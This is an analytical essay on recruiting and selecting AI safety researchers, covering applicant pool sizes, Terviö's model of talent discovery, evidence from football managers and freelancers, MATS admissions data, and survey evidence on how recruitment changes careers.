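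Adding a place costs far more than recruiting an applicant. The MATS stipend is about $18,000 for twelve weeks. If a place cost only that, recruiting another applicant would be a better use of money than adding a place only if it cost less than about $90 in the larger pool, or about $1,400 in the smaller one, including the value of the applicant's own time. Housing, computing and mentors' time raise both limits, perhaps severalfold, but the large gap between them remains.

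AI safety is somewhere between having a fixed number of places and having room for everyone. The number of places has been growing, though the supply of mentors limits how fast it can grow. Funders may well pay for more places when they see good people turned away. Some fellowships leave places empty, and a strong applicant to one of them displaces nobody. If such a fellowship accepted everyone at the level of the top 10% or above, one more applicant would be worth 0.39 on the figures above, more than twice the 0.17 for a full programme.

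### When the later applicants are weaker

All of this assumes that the added candidates are as good as the earlier ones. They may be worse, since the people best suited to the work could be the first to hear of it.

Suppose wider advertising draws a group whose average ability is half a standard deviation below the original pool's, with the same spread. The cutoff for the top 1% of the original pool is 2.33 standard deviations above that pool's average, and so 2.83 above the new group's. Only 0.24% of the new group are above it, about a quarter of the proportion in the original pool. At the cutoff for the top 0.1%, the new group's proportion is about a sixth of the original pool's. If the new group's average were a full standard deviation lower, its proportion above the top-1% cutoff would be less than a twentieth of the original pool's.

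The top 1% of applicants to MATS's summer round is 22 people. A second group of 2,203 equally good applicants would add 22 more, while the weaker group would add about five. Finding 22 among weaker applicants would take more than 9,000 of them, and each would have to prepare an application for a person or a language model to read.

A group with a lower average can still have a larger share of exceptional people if ability varies more within it. If the new group is half a standard deviation weaker on average but its spread is 25% wider, 1.2% of it is above the line, slightly more than in the original pool. Advertising to people from unusual backgrounds might widen the spread in this way, by attracting more unsuitable applicants and also more exceptional ones. Programmes could check by asking applicants how they heard of the opening and comparing how far those from each source got in the selection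 process.

Weaker applicants don't undermine the premise that a larger pool contains more of the best people, but they add to the work of finding each one. They can also do harm if a programme mistakes some of them for the best, which becomes more likely as the pool grows. In the simulations in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, a test must correlate with ability at about 0.91 for the top scorer among 100 people to have an even chance of being the most able.

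### Why employers may try too few newcomers

The calculations so far assume that a programme can see ability when it chooses. In 2009 the economist Marko Terviö modelled the opposite case, in which nobody can judge newcomers' talent until they have done the job. Employers in this model try too few new people and keep too many mediocre ones, even when talent is plentiful. Autor (2026) works through an example about film stars in a set of lecture slides, *Superstars and Mediocrities*.

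Each actor's talent is a number between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely. The number is unknown, even to the actor, until the actor's first film makes it public. A film costs $4 million to make, its quality equals the star's talent, and a career lasts at most 16 films. Actors have no other source of income, and studios are free to enter the business.

Now follow the money when novices can neither pay for their own first film nor sign away their future earnings:

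1. A novice's talent is 50 on average. Competition between studios pushes the price of quality to the point where a film with a novice just covers its cost, which is $80,000 per point.
2. After the first film, a studio will keep working with anyone who scored 50 or more, since a fresh novice would be expected to do no better. Half of all novices leave.
3. Rival studios can see the score too, so they bid for the good actors until the actors receive the whole surplus. A star with a talent of 100 earns $4 million a film. The studio that paid for the discovery gets nothing for it.
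4. The actors who stay have an average talent of 75. Novices make up 12% of the workforce, and the average film has a quality of 72.

The waste comes from rehiring actors who score a little over 50. An actor known to be a 55 will make a slightly better next film than a novice, but will never be more than a 55. A novice has a one-in-five chance of scoring above 80 and then making 15 more films at that level. The studio ignores this possibility because the actor, or a rival studio, would get the benefit. A first film is worth $15 million to a novice in expected future earnings, but novices don't have the money to pay for one.

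If the novices in Autor's example could pay towards their first film, they would pay $1.5 million. That would lower the price of quality to $50,000 a point, and an actor would then have to score 80 to cover the cost of a film.

| | Novices cannot pay | Novices pay for their trial |
|---|---|---|
| Score needed to stay | 50 | 80 |
| Share of novices who leave | 50% | 80% |
| Novices as a share of the workforce | 12% | 25% |
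| Average quality of films | 72 | 80 |
| Top star's pay per film | $4 million | $1 million |

A cut-off of 80 is also the best one in this example. It equals the average quality of all films, so anyone below it lowers that average and anyone above it raises it. In a market that discovers talent well, four novices in five leave after one attempt.

A high drop-out rate therefore does not prove that a programme has recruited badly. The right rate depends on how long the people who stay will keep working. If a successful actor made only three more films instead of 15, the best cut-off would be 67 and two thirds of novices should leave. By the same logic, someone who expects AI systems to take over most safety research within a few years should want the field to keep a larger share of the people it tries out, because it would have less time to benefit from searching for better ones.

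The failure is worst where little is known about newcomers beforehand and where a trial costs much more than the newcomer's wages. If novices' talent ranged only from 40 to 60, the better cut-off would raise the average film by less than two points instead of eight. And if a trial required only the novice's time, as a first novel does but a first film doesn't, novices could pay for it by working for little or nothing. AI safety research falls in between, since a beginner can run small experiments alone but can't easily replace a good mentor or a large computing budget.

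Autor concludes that talent is not fundamentally scarce, but that discovering it costs money. That is encouraging for anyone who wants to search, but establishing it requires evidence from real labour markets rather than an example with made-up numbers.

### Evidence from football clubs and freelancers

Football managers suit the theory well, because their results are public, they change jobs often, and a club can't learn much about a new manager without putting him in charge. *The Survival of Mediocre Superstars in the Labor Market* (Peeters, Szymanski and Terviö, 2022) uses four decades of data from English football to estimate each experienced manager's ability when a new club hired him. In more than a fifth of these hires, the manager was worse than the average recent novice. In about 40%, he fell below the cut-off that would have maximised the long-run average ability of all managers.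 Hiring novices in place of that 40% would have raised average ability by 0.1 standard deviations.

An earlier version, *The inefficient advantage of experience in the market for football managers* (2017), covered 38 years and estimated that around a quarter of experienced hires were worse than the average entrant. It gave a second reason for the failure, which is that clubs choose safe candidates because an extremely bad appointment can bankrupt them. In Erasmus School of Economics' *Are coaches of top-tier football clubs actually mediocre?*, Peeters explains that a club fighting relegation wants someone who is certain not to be terrible, and that mainly clubs with small budgets choose this way. This is sensible for the club, but football loses the chance to find out who the next great manager is.

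A gain of 0.1 standard deviations looks small, compared with almost 0.3 standard deviations of novices' talent in Autor's example. Peeters translates the football figure into two or three more managers per generation as good as Jürgen Klopp or Pep Guardiola, which shows how a slight shift in the average can matter at the top. But the same finding also limits the search argument, because in a market that fits the model closely, correcting decades of overcautious hiring would improve the typical manager only a little.

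The market seems to fail more at discovering good managers than at allocating them. In a study of nine European countries, van Ours (2026) found that more productive managers tend to work for more productive clubs, which suggests that the market allocates managers roughly correctly once clubs know who is good.

Another study of managers casts doubt on treating talent as a single number. It modelled hiring in the English Premier League from 2004–05 to 2022–23 and found that elite clubs benefit most from tactical expertise, while clubs outside the top tier benefit most from interpersonal skills, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Study finding the right rather than best football manager is key*. If research jobs differ in the same way, a larger pool can also supply a better match for each role, an advantage the calculations above leave out. A single trial, with one mentor on one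 project, would then be a weaker test of a newcomer than a first film is in Terviö's model.

The most direct evidence that employers try too few novices comes from an experiment in *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets* (Pallais, 2014). Pallais hired 952 randomly selected workers in an online marketplace and gave each a detailed or coarse public evaluation. Being hired improved the workers' later employment, and a detailed evaluation improved it further. Under plausible assumptions, the benefit to the market as a whole exceeded the cost of the experiment. Because the workers were selected at random, the result suggests that trials can be worth their cost by revealing ordinary competence, even if they don't uncover anyone exceptional.

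Novices on freelancing platforms could solve the problem themselves by working for less, but few do, according to *Beliefs, Reputation, and Barriers to Entry in Online Labor Markets* (Ahmed, Tirmazee and Wu, 2025). The novices surveyed thought employers would take a low wage as a sign of low quality, and they were also unsure of their own abilities. Someone else may therefore have to pay for the trial, even when it is cheap.

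### What changes when charities pay for the trials

In AI safety, charitable funders pay for the trial, and they don't need to recover their money from the people they discover. If a fellow goes on to do excellent safety work for a different organisation, the funder has still got what it wanted. So fellowships remove the main cause of the failure in Terviö's model, which is that whoever pays for the trial loses the benefit.

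Universities have a similar arrangement. *Hope, Signals, and Silicon* (2025) describes pre-doctoral fellowships as the academic market's response to a screening failure in PhD admissions, where committees have little reliable information about applicants. During the fellowship, an established researcher watches the candidate work for several years and can then vouch for their ability. A safety fellowship serves the same purpose but lasts only nine or twelve weeks, so it presumably reveals less.

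Once charities cover the cost, the model gives no reason to expect too few trials, and there could even be too many. Żurek estimates that research programmes will have 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026. If each spent three months full time on a programme, together they would do 500 to 600 person-years of work. In a field of one or two thousand full-time workers, that is roughly a fifth to a third of all the work done, which is close to or above the 25% done by novices in the efficient version of Autor's example. The example's numbers are invented and can't serve as a target, but the comparison gives no sign that the field has too few trials.

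There may also be a shortage of first jobs for people who finish fellowships. A short fellowship shows only part of what someone can do, so hiring them afterwards is still a risk. Small nonprofits that depend on one or two grants are like football clubs threatened with relegation. One bad appointment can do them lasting damage, so they have reason to prefer a known and adequate person to an unknown one who might be outstanding. Money for first jobs, or for replacing people who perform badly, might therefore uncover more talent than money for further fellowships.

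Two other features of the model fit AI safety poorly. Actors who leave the industry in the example have given up nothing, because they have no other way to earn a living, whereas someone who leaves a safety fellowship may have given up useful work elsewhere. And more novices don't by themselves lead to more films, so the gain comes from novices replacing mediocre veterans. Recruiters who cite the model as a reason to try more newcomers are also committed to its less welcome implication, that people already in the field should meet a higher standard.

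The most important limit of Terviö's model is that all novices look alike before their trial, so the number of applicants makes no difference. The argument supports more places for newcomers, but it supports more applicants per place only if programmes can tell some of them apart before the trial begins.

Trials may also be getting cheaper. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that AI agents let people quickly test themselves on many kinds of problem and find where their aptitude is greatest without first getting credentials. As that happens, novices can cover more of the cost themselves, which should reduce the failure that Terviö described. But the paper also warns that automation removes the routine work from which juniors used to learn, including how to judge whether a result is right. The field might then find promising people more easily but have more trouble turning them into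 experienced researchers.

### How the 2023 cost-effectiveness models treated ability

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published models that put numbers on programmes for bringing people into the field. Their unit was the quality-adjusted research year. One unit is a year's work, done now, by a research scientist at peak productivity and of average ability for machine learning, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making AI systems resist inputs designed to fool them). In *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*, the value of each participant is

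role × ability × the sum over a career of (hours × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of staying in AI).

"Role" compares the person's job with a research scientist's, so a professor counts as 10 and a doctoral student as 0.1. Ability multiplies everything else, so doubling it doubles the result. The table gives the ability assumed in the models for each programme and the estimated benefit. The last two rows are comparisons in which a funder simply pays researchers to study trojans, which are hidden behaviours planted in AI models.

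| Programme | Average ability assumed | Research years per $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship, for high-school students | about 1.1 | 4.7 |
| Summer course for undergraduates | about 0.9 | 19 |
| University student group | about 1 (doctoral students 1.5) | 140 |
| Research stipends for undergraduates | about 1 | 340 |
| Paying a scientist for one year | 10 | 170 |
| Paying a doctoral student for five years | 10 | 35 |

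Ability explained hardly any of the difference between the student programmes, whose results varied by a factor of about 70 although their assumed average abilities were similar. Other assumptions mattered far more. Switching between two plausible views of which research topics are relevant could change a programme's final value a thousandfold. The models also discounted research by 20% for each year of delay, so a paper written ten years later counted for about a tenth as much.

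The comparison between teaching students and paying researchers depended heavily on ability. Setting ability to 1 for the paid scientist cuts the scientist's result from 170 to 17. The student group is slightly behind the scientist in the table, but would then be at least five times as cost-effective.

According to a footnote, the students' figures are so close to average because publication records might justify differences of several orders of magnitude after the fact, but nobody could be nearly as confident in advance. The tenfold figure for the paid researchers rests on the more optimistic assumption that a funder can reliably pick out unusually productive people. One commenter found that every ability setting in the published code was equal to one, and asked where the factor of ten came from.

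## How well programmes recognise the best candidates

The search argument works only if talent is hidden before people apply and becomes visible soon afterwards. A programme has two chances to recognise it, first when staff read the application and again when a mentor has worked with the person for some weeks.

Psychologists who study hiring measure how well a selection score predicts later performance by its validity, the correlation between the two. Validity is 0 for a lottery and 1 for a perfect test. Its square is the share of the variation in performance that the score explains, so a score with a validity of 0.5 explains a quarter of the variation.

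### The MATS selection analysis

The most detailed evidence from AI safety is a set of 31 short analyses of MATS admissions, dated 10 May 2026. They are unsigned but use internal MATS data. One of them, *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?*, mentions that "Sanyu" re-ran part of the grading on older applications, and a MATS page describes Sanyu Rajakumar as a program manager who runs its application process. The analyses therefore appear to be MATS's assessment of itself, though many of the results are unflattering. References to "project memory" and to a settings file for Anthropic's coding assistant suggest that an AI system helped produce them.

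In summer 2026, language models screened and graded the applications before any mentor saw them. For the empirical research track, they combined the grades into a composite score:

composite = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills.

Technical execution is itself a weighted average of machine-learning engineering (50%), software engineering (30%) and mathematics (20%). Research skills count in full if the applicant's experience closely matches the work of the mentors they want, at 85% if it is in a neighbouring area, and at 60% if it is more distant.

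### Predicting whom mentors choose

The AUC is a common measure of how accurately a score predicts a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether any mentor ranked an applicant. In this example, it is the chance that a randomly chosen applicant whom some mentor ranked has a higher score than a randomly chosen applicant whom no mentor ranked. Random scores would give an AUC of about 0.5, and scores that separated the two groups perfectly would give 1.

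MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* reports an AUC of 0.82 across all 1,683 applicants to the empirical track. But MATS used the composite score to decide who reached the mentors, so most low scorers had no chance of being ranked. Among the 791 applicants who reached the mentors, the AUC is 0.68, which is better than chance, but the scores of the people mentors wanted still overlap a lot with the scores of those they didn't.

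MATS recommends automatically rejecting the bottom 30% to 40% of this last group, arguing that mentors almost never want them, but its own figures in *How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* contradict this. Mentors ranked 19% of the lowest-scoring tenth and 30% of the third-lowest tenth, but only 1.6% of the fourth. About a quarter of the people mentors ranked came from the bottom four tenths. Some of them may have reached the mentors by special routes, but the proposed cut-off would still have excluded them.

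A central application score and a direct work trial can favour different candidates. *My experience applying to MATS 6.0* reports that Neel Nanda selects fellows through a separate process that relies heavily on a work task and has no interviews. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* covers 23 people who had trained with Nanda and also went through the central grading. Mentors ranked 5 of the 9 who passed the central cut-off and 8 of the 14 who failed it, so passing made no apparent difference to their chances. Most of those rankings probably came from Nanda's own process. The trial may have revealed something the application didn't, or mentors may just prefer people they already know.

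Mentors also ranked their favourites differently from the composite. MATS's *How consistent are streams with the central composite?* compares the two rankings for 25 mentors or groups of mentors. The median correlation was 0.20, and individual values ranged from −0.60 to 0.88. Some lists had only five names, so much of that spread is chance. The rest may reflect real differences in what each project needs, in which case no single score could work well for all the mentors.

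### Predicting how fellows perform

When mentors choose fellows, they are predicting who will perform well, and the coding test shows how those predictions can differ from performance. Applicants to MATS cohorts 7 to 9, the three before summer 2026, took the same test, made by the company CodeSignal. During the fellowship, mentors rated fellows on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to its mission, and MATS averaged the four ratings into a score out of ten.

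| Cohort | Coding test: accuracy in predicting admission (AUC) | Coding test: correlation with mentors' ratings | All application data: variation in ratings explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.71 | −0.11 | 8% |
| 8 | 0.70 | −0.18 | 34% |
| 9 | 0.78 | +0.02 | 26% |

People with high coding test scores were much more likely to get in, but their mentors did not rate them any higher. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* presents this as strong evidence against using the test to select fellows.

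The evidence is weaker than three matching results suggest, because reviewers probably looked at the test when they chose fellows. Applicants with poor coding scores needed other strengths to get in, such as excellent research, so the weaker coders among the fellows tend to be stronger in other ways. This lowers the correlation between coding and ratings, and can make it negative even if coding skill helps. The test could still be useful for choosing among applicants.

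The last column of the table comes from MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*. The analysis includes each applicant's coding score, education and number of skills at different levels. For cohorts 8 and 9, it also includes reviewers' scores for research independence, publication record, technical execution and motivation. MATS sums up the results as less than 25% of the variation, although two of the three figures are higher.

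Even so, the figures are probably too high. Each model used only 55 to 67 fellows, and a model with many predictors and few people will fit some of the noise. MATS's description suggests five predictors for cohort 7 and nine for the later cohorts. On average, five columns of random numbers would explain about 9% of the variation among 57 fellows, more than the 8% that MATS found for cohort 7. The standard correction for this reduces the figure to zero for cohort 7, about 23% for cohort 8 and about 12% for cohort 9.

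Human reviewers predicted performance better than the simplest form of AI grading. The four reviewers' scores alone explained 16% of the variation in performance ratings in cohort 8 and 18% in cohort 9. A language model's counts of the skills in each application explained 5% and 6%, little more than random numbers would. MATS considers the comparison unfair to the 2026 process because it re-ran only the counts, not the full grading. The summer cohort had no ratings yet, so the analysis could not test whether the composite predicts performance.

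### Why the true validity could be higher or lower

Mentors rate only the people a programme admits, which makes the correlation between selection scores and mentors' ratings weaker than it would be among all applicants. Statisticians call this range restriction. Suppose the correlation would be 0.5 if every applicant were rated, and a programme admits the 5.7% with the highest scores. Because the people admitted have similar scores, the correlation among them falls to 0.21.

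The corrected figure of 12% for cohort 9 implies a correlation of 0.34 among fellows. If MATS had admitted people purely by that combination of data, running the same calculation backwards would give a validity of almost 0.7 among all applicants. But mentors in the earlier cohorts chose their own fellows and considered other things too, so scores varied more among fellows than in the example. The true validity is probably between 0.34 and 0.7, though there is no sign of any validity for cohort 7.

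An outside test does little to narrow this down. Anthropic and OpenAI, which run a joint research group within MATS, gave some applicants a five-hour research-engineering task they had designed independently. MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* reports a correlation of 0.05 between the composite and the task score among the 87 people who finished the task (95% confidence interval −0.17 to 0.26). They had already passed several rounds of selection, so range restriction applies here too.

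The ratings are also an imperfect measure. According to MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?*, a single factor explains 60% to 69% of the variation across the four qualities. A mentor who rates a fellow highly for research execution tends to rate the same fellow highly for commitment to the mission. This could be a halo effect, in which a good general impression of someone raises every rating. Able people may really be good at all four, but the same pattern would appear if mentors were mostly recording how much they liked someone.

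Nor do the ratings show clearly whether MATS has got better at choosing. MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* gives these figures:

| Cohort | Average rating out of 10 | Share of fellows rated 8 or higher |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7.20 | 22% |
| 7 | 7.34 | 33% |
| 8 | 7.16 | 25% |
| 9 | 7.52 | 40% |

MATS describes the ratings as remarkably stable and suspects that the applicant pool limits quality more than the selection method does. The averages stayed almost flat. However, cohort 9, the first with some central review, had the highest average and the largest share of high ratings, so there may have been a small improvement.

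Ratings could also stay flat while quality changed a lot. If mentors compare fellows with others they have recently supervised, the average will stay near 7 whether cohorts are getting better or worse. The mentors also changed from year to year, which could itself shift the ratings.

People who know MATS well disagree about whether the quality of its fellows has risen or fallen. In late 2025, in the discussion of his *AI safety undervalues founders*, Ryan Kidd wrote that MATS's bar had risen with every programme for four years and that mentors' ratings had consistently increased. But the averages above rose, fell and rose again. A critic replied to Kidd that the median fellow had obviously become worse, and that about half of fellows could not explain why AI might threaten human survival. Someone who was a fellow in both cohorts 4 and 8 guessed that quality had fallen slightly, although the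 earlier cohort had also contained more very weak people.

Part of this dispute is about what counts as talent. The critic allowed that recent fellows might be better machine-learning researchers but thought they contributed less to the field. A programme could therefore be good at predicting who will execute research well but poor at predicting who will do the most to reduce risk. Mentors' ratings can't settle which matters more, because they reflect what the mentors value.

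The critic also warned that a prestigious programme becomes a target for people who optimise for its admissions tests. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* provides a little evidence of this. In the test, 393 applicants evaluated an imaginary research project, and MATS flagged 24 of them for misusing AI tools. Those 24 scored 64.2 on average, almost the same as the 64.4 of the people who earned the top grade honestly, so the score alone would not have distinguished them from the best candidates. The flags were effective, since mentors ranked only 3 of the 24, compared with 47% of those with the top grade.

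### What a fellowship reveals

Watching someone do research for weeks should reveal more than an application form can, but several findings suggest that it still doesn't reveal enough to support the search argument.

Fellows write a research plan during the programme, and reviewers grade it. In MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?*, the correlation between these grades and mentors' ratings of the fellows was 0.23 in cohort 7, 0.11 in cohort 8 and 0.06 in cohort 9. The grades also had almost no correlation with whether fellows later published. Two reasonable ways of judging the same fellows can therefore pick out different people, which suggests that talent isn't yet obvious at that stage. This doesn't show that mentors are wrong, because the grades assess a plan rather than its execution, and MATS changed the grading scheme for cohort 9.

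Application data predict publications better, even though publications come later. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* reports an AUC of 0.72 to 0.78 for predicting whether a fellow later published at least one paper, though each model covers only 21 to 87 people and would probably do worse on new applicants. In cohorts 8 and 9, the most useful predictor was the reviewers' score for an applicant's existing publications. Recruiters can easily see those publications before a person applies, so this result supports direct invitations at least as much as an open call.

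Mentors also have little to compare a fellow with. In summer 2026, MATS had about one fellow for each mentor. Someone who supervises one or two people a year can probably tell a good fellow from a poor one, but would need many years to learn what a one-in-a-hundred fellow looks like.

The best candidates may become somewhat easier to recognise with time. In the discussion of *MATS Summer 2023 Postmortem*, a commenter from inside the programme thought it plausible that the top one to five fellows accounted for most of its impact, but said that their work and careers were hard to judge until 3 to 12 months afterwards. Even that may be too early, since the physicists' careers suggest that one or two papers are weak evidence of lasting ability.

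A fellowship can be valuable training and a reasonable way to find competent people without showing which of them are exceptional. To find the exceptional ones, funders would need to keep supporting a fairly large group of former fellows for a year or more, which makes the search much more expensive than the fellowship alone.

### Evidence from other kinds of selection

General research on hiring suggests that a validity of 0.5 would be good. *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) re-examined decades of studies and concluded that selection methods remain useful but predict performance considerably less well than psychologists had thought, because earlier reviews had corrected too much for range restriction. The 0.7 above comes from the same kind of correction at full strength, which is a reason not to treat it as a likely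 figure for MATS.

Psychologists had long regarded tests of general mental ability as the strongest predictor of job performance. The new estimates also suggest that structured interviews, in which every candidate answers the same planned questions, may be stronger, according to *Is cognitive ability the best predictor of job performance* from SIOP, the professional society for work psychologists. The revised validity is 0.42 for structured interviews and 0.31 for tests of mental ability. A programme could do somewhat better by combining several methods that measure different things than by using the best one alone.

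*Revisiting predictor–criterion construct congruence*, by Hough and Oswald, summarises findings that selection methods whose content matches the job generally predict performance better than general ones. A short research task in the applicant's own area should therefore predict more than a standard coding test, which fits what MATS found. But these findings mostly concern ordinary jobs, and a method that separates adequate employees from poor ones may not separate excellent researchers from good ones.

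Programmes that train doctors as researchers offer a closer comparison. Brass, Tomaiuolo and colleagues compared applicants' records with their outcomes during and after combined MD-PhD programmes. No measure, alone or combined with others, predicted performance in the programme, later research effort or choice of workplace, even between the top and bottom fifths. All of these people had been admitted, so range restriction probably hides some predictive value here too. Still, among people who pass a demanding first selection, the usual records seem to be of very little use in predicting who will go furthest. Research funders face the same difficulty, and Sorzano and Pueche-Granados found past performance to be only an imperfect guide to later work.

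### How many exceptional applicants a programme misses

Suppose that ability and scores both follow bell curves and that MATS admitted the 126 summer applicants with the highest scores. With a validity of 0.5, it would admit about 8.5 of the 22 people in the top 1%, or just under two in five. With a validity of 0.7, it would admit about two in three of them. A lottery would admit 1.3 of them.

The table shows how many exceptional people the programme would admit at different validities, and how that number would change if it either improved its selection or attracted twice as many applicants of the same quality. The programme has 126 places in every case.

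| Validity now | Exceptional people admitted | After raising validity by 0.1 | After doubling applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.6 | 6.3 | 5.5 |
| 0.4 | 6.3 | 8.5 | 8.0 |
| 0.5 | 8.5 | 11.2 | 11.3 |
| 0.6 | 11.2 | 14.2 | 15.5 |
| 0.7 | 14.2 | 17.7 | 21.0 |

Raising validity by 0.1 finds more exceptional people than doubling the pool when validity is below about 0.5, and fewer when it is above that. At a validity of 0.3, another 2,203 applications would bring in only about one more exceptional fellow, because the programme would overlook nearly nine in ten of the exceptional people in the larger pool.

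These figures may overstate how well selection works, since they are based on the assumption that scores are as informative at the top of the range as elsewhere. MATS thinks that it can use its data to identify people who are unlikely to succeed, but that ranking people within the top fifth is largely guesswork. If so, the programme would admit fewer of the 22 than the table shows, and better selection would be more valuable.

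A rejected applicant can still try again or apply elsewhere. If two programmes each had a validity of 0.5 and made unrelated mistakes, an exceptional person who applied to both would have a 62% chance of getting into at least one. But the programmes read similar CVs, so they probably overlook many of the same people. MATS found that returning applicants did better than first-time ones, mainly because more of them got through the early stages. They may have improved in the meantime, or the weaker ones may not have reapplied.

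If the additional applicants are weaker, wider publicity can leave a programme with fewer exceptional fellows, even though the pool contains more exceptional people. If the second group of 2,203 averages half a standard deviation below the first, with the same spread, it adds only about five exceptional people, but also many others who score well by luck and take places. The number of exceptional people admitted would then fall from 8.5 to about 8.1 with a validity of 0.5, but rise from 14.2 to about 15 with a validity of 0.7.

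A programme in this position should improve its selection before it advertises more widely. To find out whether it is in this position, a programme needs to estimate its validity without range restriction. The simplest way is to admit a few people it would normally reject on their scores and compare how they do with how the others do. If MATS gave ten of its 126 places to such people, it would lose less than one of the 8.5 exceptional fellows in an average round, and after several rounds it would know whether it had been rejecting people on their scores who were as good as those it admitted.

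## Open recruitment compared with targeted search

Under the search argument, a programme deserves credit only for how much it changes an exceptional person's contribution to the field. Nobody can observe what that person would have contributed without the programme, so the evidence comes from people's accounts of their own careers and from studies of talent in other fields.

### Never, later or less skilled

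Without the programme, someone might never have entered the field, or might have entered later, or at the same time but with less skill. The table shows how much of the person's contribution is due to the programme in each case, assuming they contribute the same amount each year. The last column is for readers who expect AI systems to take over most safety research soon.

| Without the programme, the person would have | Programme's share over ten years of work | Programme's share over three years |
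|---|---|---|
| Never entered | 100% | 100% |
| Entered six months later | 5% | 17% |
| Entered at the same time but achieved 10% less | 10% | 10% |

These shares refine *c* in the formula for the search argument, which treated joining as all or nothing. Suppose that, without the programme, a fifth of its exceptional fellows would never have entered the field, two fifths would have entered six months later, and two fifths would have been 10% less effective. The programme could then be credited with 26% of their combined contribution over ten years, or 31% over three. Most of the credit in both cases comes from the fifth who would never have entered.

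*The case for AI safety capacity building work* includes career histories of each kind. Neel Nanda expected to go into finance and nearly accepted a full-time job at the trading firm Jane Street. A call with 80,000 Hours persuaded him that he was being too perfectionist about AI safety careers, and he later spent a year on internships in the field. Catherine Brewer, now a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, guesses that she entered the field about six months sooner because she met people at Oxford who took AI safety seriously. Her colleague Julian Hazell thinks he would probably have ended up in AI governance anyway, but that a grant and a GovAI fellowship made him useful much faster.

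Marius Hobbhahn's case fits none of the three neatly. He had been preparing for AI safety work since 2015, so he would almost certainly have entered the field without MATS. But he says Apollo Research "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS", where he developed Apollo's research agenda and met its first staff. If founding Apollo was much more valuable than whatever he would have done instead, MATS deserves a lot of credit even though it did not recruit him.

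Recruiters can also do harm. A commenter on *AI safety undervalues founders* described helping with recruitment workshops for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety organisation, between 2018 and 2020. The clearest change in plans came from a participant who had little interest in AI safety beforehand and then decided to work on it. A few months later, that person left a job outside machine learning to work at OpenAI on making AI more capable. The commenter still guesses that the workshops did more good than harm.

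Ryan Kidd replied that only about 2% of MATS alumni work on capabilities at leading AI companies. A comment on Bergal's essay, apparently from someone at MATS, gives a ratio of eight alumni in safety jobs to one in capabilities. If 80% work on safety, that ratio implies 10% in capabilities, perhaps more than Kidd's 2% because it counts a wider range of employers. Both figures are low, but each person who goes into capabilities matters more when the search is for exceptional people, since someone who would have been an exceptional safety researcher may be just as exceptional at capabilities work.

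### Evidence that recruitment changes careers

Bergal argues that organised efforts reliably change what people work on, including people who go on to do very valuable work. She has a stake in this claim because her team at Coefficient Giving funds these efforts and gave away over $150 million in 2025. She moved to the team full time because she thought its work was several times as valuable as grants for technical research, though she believes the gap has since narrowed.

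Her main statistical evidence is the 2023 survey in which 60% of 329 people named something her team funded among their four biggest influences. The question was open-ended, and people could answer with "my partner" or "inherent curiosity". These are some of the results:

| Influence | Share naming it | People |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 25% | 82 |
| 80,000 Hours | 20% | 66 |
| Effective altruism conferences | 12% | 38 |
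| Writing by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early advocate of AI safety | 11% | 37 |
| MATS | 2% | 6 |
| AI Safety Fundamentals online course | 2% | 5 |

The low figures for MATS and the online course are weak evidence about those programmes now, because the survey mostly captured effects from 2020 to 2022, when both were new. Bergal warns against treating the results as current. She adds that people now more often encounter AI safety directly, whereas many earlier entrants came to it through effective altruism.

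Bergal also acknowledges that the sample was ad hoc and recruited partly through organisations that do this kind of recruitment. Respondents knew that Coefficient Giving was asking, which may have brought its grantees to mind. Her team tries to correct for some of these problems when it uses the data.

A larger problem is that the survey has no comparison group of similar people who never met a university group or spoke to 80,000 Hours. The 60% amounts to about 197 people. If one in ten of them would have done something else without recruitment, it added about 20 people, and if half would have, it added about 99. The survey is consistent with both estimates, because people can name an influence as important even if they would have entered the field without it. For example, someone who went to a student group and also read Yudkowsky might name both, though either alone might have been enough.

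The survey also doesn't show whether the best researchers were the ones who needed recruiting. Coefficient Giving could check whether respondents with the strongest later records name its programmes as often as the others do. A programme could compare how many of the applicants it narrowly admitted and how many of those it narrowly rejected were in the field three years later. That would measure a fellowship's effect on borderline applicants, who may be quite different from exceptional ones, but it would be better evidence than recollection.

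Evidence for recruitment isn't necessarily evidence for *open* recruitment. Several of the people in Bergal's histories entered the field because someone picked them out. Gabriel Wu, now at OpenAI, remembers that students in Harvard's AI safety group noticed him and kept pushing him to apply to things. Aric Floyd, who hosts videos about AI, gives much of the credit to people who approached him personally and to a workshop that invited him. He took the workshop's high spending on each participant as a sign that his involvement mattered.

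Even the student groups were selective in a sense, because universities had already chosen their members. Five of the nine people whose histories Bergal describes in detail were students at Harvard, Oxford or Cambridge. Much of the success she reports came from approaching able people where they were already concentrated, which is closer to a targeted search than to an open call with thousands of applicants.

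Writing was the most open influence in the survey, since anyone can read a book or a blog. Respondents named six authors, including Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a total of 101 times, though one respondent could name several. Writing costs nothing per additional reader, and readers don't have to give up a summer. But Bergal says most people who produce such content should expect few readers, whereas a workshop or course can change careers without being outstanding.

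### Ngo's case for targeting the best

Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, came to the opposite policy by taking heavy tails more seriously. In a post from around the end of 2025, he wrote that he used to half believe that the early advocates of AI safety were lucky to be right, and that founders such as Elon Musk were lucky too. He now thinks that people can succeed repeatedly because they are good, so he tries to reach only the very best people and no longer wants to recruit large numbers in the hope that something comes of it.

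People usually draw the opposite conclusion from heavy tails. As the software engineer Ben Kuhn points out, the standard advice is to try as many candidates as possible and accept a high failure rate, as start-up investors do, because outliers matter so much.

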